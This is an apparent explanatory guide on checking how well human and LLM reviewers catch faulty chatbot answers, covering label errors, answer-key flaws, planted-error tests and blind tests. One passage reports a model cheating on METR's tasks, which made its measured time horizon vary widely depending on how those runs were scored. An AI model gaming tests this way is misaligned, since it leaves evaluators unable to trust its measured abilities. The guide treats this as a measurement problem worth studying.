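A perfect reviewer would reject only 95 of the 140 answers labelled faulty, for a measured catch rate of 68%. The reviewer's true-pass rate would still look excellent, at 99.4%. Because faults are rare, even a small expert error rate on the many sound answers causes a large number of them to be labelled faulty. A reviewer who made exactly the same mistakes as the expert would score 100% on both measures, and an office that trusted the labels would choose that reviewer over the perfect one.

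The remedy that takes the least work is to recheck the answers where the reviewer's verdict differs from the label. With a perfect reviewer there would be 50 of these, all of them labelling errors. But if the expert and the reviewer both overlook a missing deadline, the verdict matches the label and nobody rechecks the answer. The office therefore also needs to recheck a random sample of the answers where the two match.

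### Answer keys and automatic tests

People write exact answers and automatic tests, so these can be wrong too, even though they look safer than human opinion. Several audits in 2026 found many errors in them. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that METR's maintainers also examined. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed, rather than a random sample. Flawed tests were bound to be concentrated there, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail. The 59.4% rate is therefore weak evidence about the other 362 problems, but the audit does imply that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, had flawed tests.

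This way of choosing problems also misses tests that accept bad repairs, as happened with some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected. Such a test makes the problem look solved, so the problem would not appear on a list of frequent failures. The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. The labels for those problems may be correct, but a model that has memorized the solution can match them without any skill.

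OpenAI also found faults in about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. This figure better indicates how common such faults are, because the tasks weren't selected for being failed often. Benchmarks with exact answers can contain errors too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains the FrontierMath benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, published a corrected edition in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always make its answer wrong, so the share of wrong answers in the old key may have been lower.

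Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that really solves 60% of the problems will be marked wrong on 43% of them, and errors in the key cause only 7% of those failures. A model that solves 95% will be marked wrong on just under 10%, and errors in the key cause about half of those failures. Anyone who studies the failures of a very good model may therefore be studying mostly mistakes in the key.

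#### When passing the test is not enough

Even with a correct test, reviewers must decide what counts as a pass. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model did the same work. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher values would be doubtful even if the model had never cheated.

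A successful cheat passes an automatic test, so someone has to decide whether a pass means reaching the required result by any means or only by permitted ones. If the tester decides after seeing the results, it is hard to rule out that a preference for one result influenced the decision. Publishing the result under each rule, as METR did, lets readers see how much the choice changes the result.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing even when its answer key is flawless. Researchers say that such a benchmark lacks construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many have weaknesses in how they define what they measure, choose tasks to represent it and score the results. The chatbot office could make the same mistake. If its reference labels record only whether the eligibility rules are accurate, the test will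 not show whether reviewers notice that a citizen would apply too late, even if every label is right.

### Expert consensus

If there is no answer key or test, an office can ask experts, but it then needs to know whether they are applying the same standard. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) check this before they test an LLM judge. Their example is how AI models report the news.

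Senior experts first explain in interviews how they assess particular outputs, and a small team turns their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts, who didn't help write the standards, then label the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. If their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.67, the team looks for ambiguities in the standards and revises them. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements to produce the reference labels. The team tests the judge only after these labels are set, using outputs it held back while developing the judge. From then on, the team keeps the labels fixed and adjusts the judge to match them.

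To pass its test, the judge needs an F1 score above 0.70. For each category, F1 combines the share of outputs the judge assigned to it that belong there with the share of outputs belonging there that the judge assigned to it. The F1 scores below are averages across categories, with more weight given to common ones.

| Label | Experts' alpha (95% interval) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
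| Source under state control | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality of the response | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

It makes sense to test whether the experts agree with each other first, because if they don't, a judge's agreement with one of them is weak evidence of the judge's quality. Each test set had only about 100 to 160 items, so the results are less certain than a list of passes suggests. The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the threshold, and the intervals for state control and neutrality extend well below it.

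The threshold for the judge would also be too low for the chatbot office. In a batch where 90% of the answers are sound, a judge that passed everything would get a weighted F1 of 0.85. Goldfarb and colleagues' judge did much more than pass everything, since its scores remain between 0.73 and 0.95 when every category counts equally. But an office with few faulty answers should set separate minimums for the catch rate and the true-pass rate.

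Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had to devise their own way of rating sources without the experts' standards or labels to learn from. On identifying bad sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with the experts far better (a kappa of 0.79) than the agents did (0.30 and 0.03). Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capable models cannot replace the experts' reasoning. It is safer to conclude only that the agents' standards differed from the experts', not that they were worse, because the agents had to guess what these experts would call a bad source. The agents also had only one round of revision.

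Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus can be wrong, and that another equally qualified panel might produce different labels. The office could test this by having a second panel label some of the same answers. It should also collect the labels before the experts see any AI verdict, which could sway them.

### How many people should label each output

An office that can pay for 1,000 labels could get one label for each of 1,000 answers, or 20 labels for each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice in a simulation based on five sets of human ratings. They simulated one model whose responses followed the same pattern as the human ratings, and a worse one whose responses were partly random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show a statistically significant difference between the two.

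The answer depended mainly on how they compared the models with people. Accuracy uses only the most common label for each item. Total variation uses the whole split of opinion, by adding up the differences between the share of people and the share of the model's responses that chose each label. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the same work, points out that two comments can have the same majority label even though people are much more united about one of them. Accuracy ignores that difference, and total variation counts it. These are the results for three of the datasets when the worse model's responses were 30% noise:

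| Dataset | Ratings needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Ratings needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* opens by claiming that a reliable benchmark needs at least ten raters per example, but later explains that this does not apply to accuracy, for which one or two were enough on four of the five datasets.

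The high numbers of raters for total variation also need caution. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments. Eight can be enough in the simulation because it adds noise to the worse model's responses on every item, but a real chatbot may fail on only one kind of question. If 10% of its answers were faulty, a sample of eight would contain no faulty answer 43% of the time, however many people rated each one. The simulation's result also depended on the statistical method. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters for total variation was between one and eight on all five datasets. They have not checked their results against newly collected ratings.

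Other studies reach different conclusions about whether to add raters or items, partly because they address different questions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined whether a repeated study would rank systems in the same order. For the same budget, rankings were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that simulations that account for each rater's habits require more raters. With one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot-safety data and from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data. It also found that results vary more when separate groups of raters receive separate batches of items. If the office gave the first 500 answers to one panel and the rest to a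 stricter one, the difference in strictness could look like a difference between the answers.

For pass-or-fail labels, the office has better reason to label many answers once or twice each than to collect dozens of labels for a few. It could use any remaining budget to collect more labels for answers where the first ones conflict.

More labels will not help if most people make the same mistake. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* notes that larger panels are not guaranteed to be more reliable than smaller ones. Suppose each official has a 40% chance of noticing the missing deadline and giving the right label, independently of the others. The majority of three officials would then be right 35% of the time, and the majority of 11 only 25%. Instructing officials to look for the deadline would help more than enlarging the panel.

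### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreements remain after everyone has read carefully and understood the instructions. One official may think an answer is too blunt for a worried applicant, while another finds its directness helpful. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that testers make a mistake when they force such cases into a single correct label.

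Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why people's labels differ. People may interpret the task differently, make careless errors, or consider two verdicts reasonable and have to choose one. A form with only "pass" and "fail" doesn't show which of these happened, so the researchers ask raters for a response set, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable.

Suppose 40% of officials think only "fail" is reasonable for the blunt answer, and the other 60% would accept either verdict. If nine in ten of that 60% choose "pass", then 54% of all officials choose "pass", and it becomes the reference label. A judge is then marked wrong for failing the answer, which every official would accept, and marked right for passing it, which 40% of officials consider wrong. Response sets would show that everyone accepts "fail" and only 60% accept "pass".

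Such cases can change which judge looks best, because people and language models may tend to choose differently when they have to pick between two reasonable verdicts. The published version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the largest gap, judges chosen by the usual method performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The comparison assumes that response sets reflect people's views better than forced choices do.

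The method takes little work to adopt. Guerdan and colleagues note that on a yes-or-no task, a third option such as "maybe" captures the same information if raters know to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The office must still decide whether to send the blunt answer or hold it back. It can set a policy, for example to hold back any answer that more than a third of officials consider unacceptable, and then test whether the judge's decisions match the policy.

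The disagreement over the missing deadline is different because the office can settle it by deciding that an answer must include the deadline. Treating every dispute as a legitimate difference of opinion would leave such gaps in place.

### Choosing which outputs people label

Expert labels are expensive, so most offices will label only a sample. A random sample is fair on average, but a small one may happen to contain unusually easy or unusually difficult answers. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to detect such samples before anyone pays for labels. If the chatbot office could afford 100 expert labels, it would proceed as follows:

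1. Have the LLM judge and several other models score all 1,000 answers.
2. Measure how well the judge agrees with each of the other models on the full set, and take the average.
3. Draw 20 random samples of 100 answers and calculate the same average for each.
4. Send the experts the sample whose average is closest to that of the full set, and measure the judge's agreement with the experts on it.

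The method assumes that if a judge's agreement with other models is typical on a sample, its agreement with people will be typical on that sample too. In tests on 15 datasets with four measures of agreement, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than random sampling's. Unell and colleagues calculate that it needs 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy, and that it would save $1,041.67 on a medical dataset that experts must label. The advantage was smaller when the goal was only to determine whether a judge exceeded a minimum standard, with the method beating random sampling in about 65% of comparisons.

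If the judge and the other models all fail to detect missing deadlines, their agreement provides no information about that error. The sample may then include too many or too few outputs with missing deadlines, as a random sample may. But the method chooses from random samples, so it is unlikely to do much worse than a single random sample.

A sample can give a good estimate of overall agreement but a poor estimate of the catch rate. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are faulty, a sample of 100 contains about ten faulty ones. A catch rate of 0.6 measured on ten answers has a standard error of about 0.15, which is too imprecise to distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a good one. To measure the catch rate well, the office needs more faulty answers, even if the sample is already typical of the chatbot's output.

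### Tests that are easier than the real task

A judge can score well against good labels and still fail at its job if the test is easier. Developers often validate a judge by having it rank many AI systems and comparing the ranking with one based on human votes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that agreement on rankings can hide disagreement about individual outputs, and recommends measuring agreement on both.

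Rankings are also easier to get right when the systems differ greatly. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out that developers mostly use judges to compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same model. They compared the rankings of popular automatic evaluators with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. They calculated it for all pairs, and then only for pairs that the evaluator scored less than two points apart, which is roughly the improvement that recent papers report.

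| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs under two points apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. For AlpacaEval, this share falls from about 93% to 60%, while tossing a coin would give 50%. A developer who cites the tau of 0.87 to defend a two-point improvement is relying mostly on much easier comparisons.

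Part of the fall is unavoidable, since any measuring instrument does worst on small differences. Some of it may also come from the reference labels. Human votes only roughly separate two systems of nearly equal quality, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge recent doubts about Chatbot Arena's reliability. The number of close pairs was sometimes small, so the exact values are uncertain. Even so, a developer can't claim to have shown a small improvement if neither the judge nor the human votes can measure it reliably.

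AlpacaEval's design contributes to the problem. It compares every system with the same fixed opponent and reports how often the system wins. If the opponent is much stronger than two systems, both will lose nearly every time, and their scores will hardly differ. Xu and colleagues found this weakness even when they ranked systems using only human votes against one fixed opponent. Tau with the official Chatbot Arena ranking was below 0.6 for all ten opponents they tried, and lowest, at 0.40, for the one AlpacaEval uses. Mixing several opponents within the same budget did not consistently improve the results.

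An office choosing between two versions of its chatbot should therefore test its judge on answers from those two versions. It could have both versions answer the same questions, drop the questions on which the answers are equally good, and ask experts to label the rest. If the judge cannot match the experts, the office should not let it choose just because it can tell a good chatbot from a terrible one.

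## Planting known errors to measure what a review catches

Faulty chatbot answers are rare, so a small random sample contains too few to measure well what share of them the review catches. The office can create more by putting errors into sound answers. It knows where these errors are because it planted them, so it can count how many the review finds.

### Running the test

Suppose the office has 200 answers that an official has checked carefully and found to be sound. It could proceed as follows:

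1. Choose the fault types. The list should cover mistakes that would harm citizens, such as a wrong income limit, a link to the wrong form or a missing deadline.
2. Pick 100 of the answers at random and put one fault in each. Record every change, and have a second official confirm that it is a fault and that a careful reviewer could find it.
3. Shuffle the 100 altered answers together with the 100 untouched ones.
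4. Run the review with its usual instructions.
5. Count how many altered answers the review rejects (catches) and how many untouched answers it rejects (false alarms).
6. Report both rates with an interval, and list the catches for each fault type.

The instructions in step 4 matter because a reviewer told to hunt for errors may find more than in ordinary work. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, criticises two earlier tests for using a prompt designed to extract errors, which measured what the models could find rather than what a review would find.

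Without the untouched answers, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Some models come close to rejecting everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B claimed to find errors in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. A spot check found that some of the claims were wrong and others identified real but minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. The office should therefore check apparent false alarms before counting them, because an untouched answer may contain a real fault that the official overlooked.

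If a review rejects 71 of 100 altered answers and 9 of 100 untouched ones, its catch rate is 0.71, its true-pass rate is 0.91, and its J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) is 0.62. Some of the 71 rejections probably had nothing to do with the planted fault. If reviewers also wrongly reject 9% of the altered answers whose planted fault they miss, they noticed only about 68 of the faults and rejected about three more answers by luck. Asking reviewers for their reasons would show which rejections were lucky.

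### How many faults the test needs

For a catch rate q0 measured on n planted faults, the usual approximate 95% interval is

q0 ± 1.96 × √(q0 × (1 − q0) / n)

Catching 71 of 100 planted errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 80% for the catch rate. Halving the width of that interval would take 400 planted errors. The rates for individual error types are much less certain, since 25 errors of one type would give an interval of about 18 percentage points either way.

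The formula breaks down when the review catches everything, because the interval then has no width. A better approach is to ask how easily a weaker reviewer could have got the same result. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all of n faults with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 faults and 4.8% for 59. To claim a catch rate above 95% with 95% confidence, the office therefore needs 59 catches out of 59. If it wants to allow a miss, it needs more faults:

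| Claim, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if the review misses none | Faults needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Catch rate above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Catch rate above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The office has to choose the number of faults and the number of permitted misses in advance, because the confidence level would no longer hold if it kept adding faults after each failure until the review passed. The test is also hard to pass, since a reviewer who catches 98% of faults has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than 95%.

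These calculations treat each fault as a separate trial, but ten faults in one long document provide less information than ten separate trials if the reviewer skimmed all of it.

### Earlier tests on journals and code

Medical journals used planted errors long before anyone tested language models with them. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions.

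Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) later ran a larger test at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They sent 607 of its reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the nine. The error they found most often was biased randomization (an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments). Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of the others.

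The reviewers varied widely around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors each reviewer caught in the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and differed only by chance, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4.

Reviewers who catch 30% of planted errors may reject more than 30% of the faulty papers when each paper contains several errors. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who finds one may stop looking for others. The chatbot office avoids this complication by planting a single fault in each answer.

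Schroter and colleagues also gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught course, but neither had more than a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

OpenAI used planted errors to train and test reviewers of computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an LLM critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although this rule was not strict. The researchers then used people's ratings of critiques, mostly critiques of the altered code, to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that points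 out problems in an answer.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. The models also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT's comments reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working alone.

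CriticGPT also found faults that nobody had planted. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

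*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and gets a positive reaction from developers more than 80% of the time. That suggests the comments are useful, but developers can't react to a bug that the model failed to mention, so estimating how many it misses would still require planted errors.

### Three tests of AI reviewers in 2026

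Three studies put errors into scientific papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers from two fields. Those papers were too recent for the models to have seen in training. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference to study what affects a reviewer's attention.

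| Study | Papers | Planted errors | Catch rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | 30% to 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 | 1% to 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 | 2% to 81% |
| Alharbi | 55 in machine learning | 145 | 6% to 25% |

The errors, models and instructions all differed between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank fields or methods. Alharbi tested only Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, two open-weight models that were well over a year old. The lowest figures in Zubeldia and colleagues' study come from two small models that their developers had trained specifically to review papers.

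#### Omissions and the benefit of pooling

The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that the models caught them easily. To make the test harder, he deleted text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 then caught the most errors, 71 of the 100, and Reviewer3, a commercial service, caught the fewest, 30.

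Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers picked the results they liked. Some sound papers lack them too, so a reviewer who doesn't mention their absence hasn't necessarily misjudged the paper. But the result is a warning for the chatbot office, because an answer that omits the deadline contains no false sentence for a reviewer to notice.

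Pooling the systems produces many more comments to read, which the figure of 93 doesn't reflect. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems in Litvak's main table made 3,641 in total, many presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many comments were correct. He also checked only some of the planted errors by hand. The gap between the best and worst systems is far too large for these problems or chance to explain, but he warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors.

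#### Fault type and severity

Zubeldia and colleagues tested 12 reviewing systems on astrophysics papers and 11 of them on machine learning papers. They made four versions of each paper, one untouched and three with up to four errors each. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant forms. A language model proposed each change, and a program checked that the altered paper still compiled. The average catch rates in the table exclude the two small models that caught almost nothing.

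| Fault type | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
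| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

A less severe error can be easier to spot than a more severe one. In the general category, a typing error counted as "subtle" and an unsupported claim counted as "clear", but the typing error was easier to spot. An office that planted mostly spelling mistakes would get a flattering catch rate that had little to do with harm to citizens.

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, since a reviewer may have to read the cited work to find them. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves some of the cited papers. In astrophysics it caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Anthropic's Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical did not have this advantage, probably because the other models had already learned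 more of the literature.

#### Instructions and false alarms

The instructions had a large effect in both studies that varied them. With the same model and tools, Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report in one sentence, and 61% when they gave it long, structured instructions. In machine learning, it caught 34% and 73%. Alharbi's two models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check the text against the tables and figures. Better instructions are worth trying before a more expensive model, though Alharbi's models still missed most of the errors.

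Instructions that raise the catch rate can also cause more false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors with the long instructions and 69% with a shorter version, but the share of its comments on untouched papers that were clearly false rose from 3% to 17%.

The false-rejection rate that the chatbot office needs differs from this share. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false. If those three were on different papers, a fifth of the papers received a false criticism. An office that rejected an answer after any criticism would have to count the answers that were falsely criticized rather than the false comments.

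The figures for false alarms are also less certain than those for catches. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of language models to assess both. The models agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error, because they could check the record of planted errors. They agreed much less on whether a new criticism was false. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions about catches and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the researcher rejected. Nobody checked the panel's decisions about false alarms in this way.

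#### Using planted errors to test for distraction

Alharbi gave the models the same papers with no author names, with prestigious affiliations and with obscure ones, to see whether reviewers look less carefully at work from famous institutions. He found no significant effect on the scores or the catch rate. The obscure institutions were fictitious, so the result may not apply to real institutions with a modest reputation.

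Adding the figures to the text lowered Qwen's catch rate under the ordinary prompt from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%, but both models gave the papers higher scores. Someone who looked only at the scores would not have known that the models were missing more errors. Even on text alone, the scores were a poor guide to quality. Both models gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers averaged 3.4 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances.

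Pixtral proposed the errors and judged whether each review, including its own, had caught them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them, and there was no sign that Pixtral favoured its own reviews. Even so, a separate judge would have made the comparison between the two models more convincing.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

In ordinary work, the office doesn't know how many faults a batch contains. It can estimate the number if two reviewers search the same batch separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 faults and reviewer B finds 30, with 24 in common. A found 24 of B's 30 faults, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all the faults in the batch, then A's 40 faults are 80% of the total, which must be 50:

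estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together they found 46 different faults (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

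The office must confirm that the faults are real before applying the formula. If A and B had each also reported ten imaginary faults, with no overlap between them, the formula would give 50 × 40 / 24, or about 83.

More seriously, the formula assumes that A's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether B found it. But usually some faults are easy for both reviewers to find and others are hard for both. Suppose a batch contains 100 faults, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

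| | Faults in batch | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

The formula gives an estimate of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 faults in total. The reviewers found 66 different faults, so the office would think about eight were left when there were actually 34. The easy faults inflate the overlap, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

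Planted errors can show how large this mistake is in practice, because the true total is known. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 71% of the 177 errors and Claude Code with the long instructions caught 61%. From these figures and the correlation of 0.27 between their catches, the two systems together caught about 146 errors, and the formula would estimate a total of about 155. The systems had only a weak tendency to miss the same errors, but that was enough to make the formula estimate that nine errors were left when the true number was 31.

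The estimate leaves out faults that neither reviewer can see. If the batch in the first example also contained 20 answers with missing deadlines, and neither A nor B noticed missing deadlines, the formula would still give 50. The estimate can instead be too high if each reviewer specialises in faults that the other overlooks. Unless the office has reason to expect such specialisation, it should treat the result as a minimum.

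### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A catch rate for planted faults applies to real work only if natural faults are about as hard to find. Planted faults may be easier. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues changed the number of galaxies from 14 to 140 in the abstract but not in the rest of the text, so a reviewer could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about galaxies. By contrast, when a chatbot gets an income limit wrong, it may repeat the error throughout its answer, and only a reviewer who knows the rule will notice. Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, especially if the tester keeps those that an earlier reviewer missed, as OpenAI's contractors did.

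McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with natural ones that contractors had found in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. But a person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, so natural bugs in general may not be easier to catch than planted ones.

The choice of bugs also affected how good CriticGPT looked. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. A version of CriticGPT without its final search step had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. An office that uses planted errors to improve its LLM judge therefore also needs to test the judge on natural errors.

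A partial remedy is for the office to save every answer it had to correct after a complaint and put the original version back into the review. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) did something similar with scientific papers, starting with 6,018 whose authors had withdrawn them because of critical errors. Many of the authors' comments didn't say what the error was, and filtering left 2,190 papers. A manual check then removed others, including those whose errors no reviewer could be expected to find from the manuscript, such as a bug in the researchers' code.

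These faults are natural, but they are not a fair sample, because somebody had to notice them. Citizens seldom complain about a missing deadline, so a test made from complaints would contain too few faults of that kind and would probably overstate the catch rate. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark that uses planted errors, points out another difficulty: a withdrawn paper may contain errors besides the one its author reported. A reviewer who mentions a different error may therefore be right.

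The office can also adjust the planted-error result to match the faults that occur in practice:

overall catch rate = sum over fault types of (share of natural faults × catch rate for that type)

With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 73% to 80% of the errors of every other type. Its overall catch rate was 61% because Zubeldia and colleagues planted roughly equal numbers of each type. If 70% of natural errors concerned citations and the rest were evenly divided among the other types, the same reviewer would catch about 36%.

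The share of natural faults that belongs to each type is usually unknown. Litvak suggests estimating these shares by dividing the number of faults of each type that a review finds in real work by its catch rate for that type. If reviewers catch 10% of the missing deadlines that were planted and find three missing deadlines in real answers, the real answers probably contained about 30. He acknowledges that this method fails for fault types that no reviewer catches. The estimate also depends on the planted faults of each type being as hard to find as the natural ones.

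Experts can check the mistakes a reviewer reports in real work. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that an LLM-based system had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. This is good evidence that most of the system's reports are correct, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the system missed. Planted errors provide some evidence about the misses, so using both tests is better than using either alone.

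Planting an error may leave traces, such as a sentence in a different style from the rest of the answer. McAleese and colleagues checked for such traces by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and found that small models struggled. The office could ask someone who doesn't know the eligibility rules to guess which answers it has altered. If that person does much better than chance, the reviewers may also be recognising the alterations rather than the errors.

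Even with these remedies, planted faults are not a representative sample of natural ones, so a poor result is easier to act on than a good one. If officials overlook most of the planted cases where a deadline is missing, the office has good reason to change its instructions, however often deadlines are missing in practice. If they catch all 59 planted faults, the office can claim a catch rate above 95%, but only for faults like those it planted.

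## Blind tests of a whole review procedure

An official who knows that a set of answers is a test will probably read them more carefully than usual. The resulting catch rate measures how well the review works when everyone is trying hard. In a blind test, the people being tested don't know which cases the tester has planted, so their performance should be closer to normal.

A test of the reviewers alone also misses errors made after they give their verdicts. Suppose the officials reject 90% of the faulty chatbot answers, a supervisor wrongly overturns one in ten of those rejections, and a spreadsheet error loses one in twenty of the rest. The whole procedure stops only 77% of the faulty answers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). To find the later losses, the office has to track planted answers from the chatbot's log to the final report.

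### How to set up the test

The person who knows which answers are planted should take no part in the review. Before the test, this person records which answers contain a planted fault, what each fault is and what verdict each answer should get, and gives a sealed copy of the record to a second person. The planted answers then join the queue by the normal route, in the same format as the others and with plausible times and topics.

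The secret-holder reveals which answers were planted only after the final report is signed, so that the test covers the last steps of the review. This must happen before anyone acts on the report, because a planted fault could otherwise reach a citizen. For the same reason, the secret-holder needs a way to remove planted answers that pass the review.

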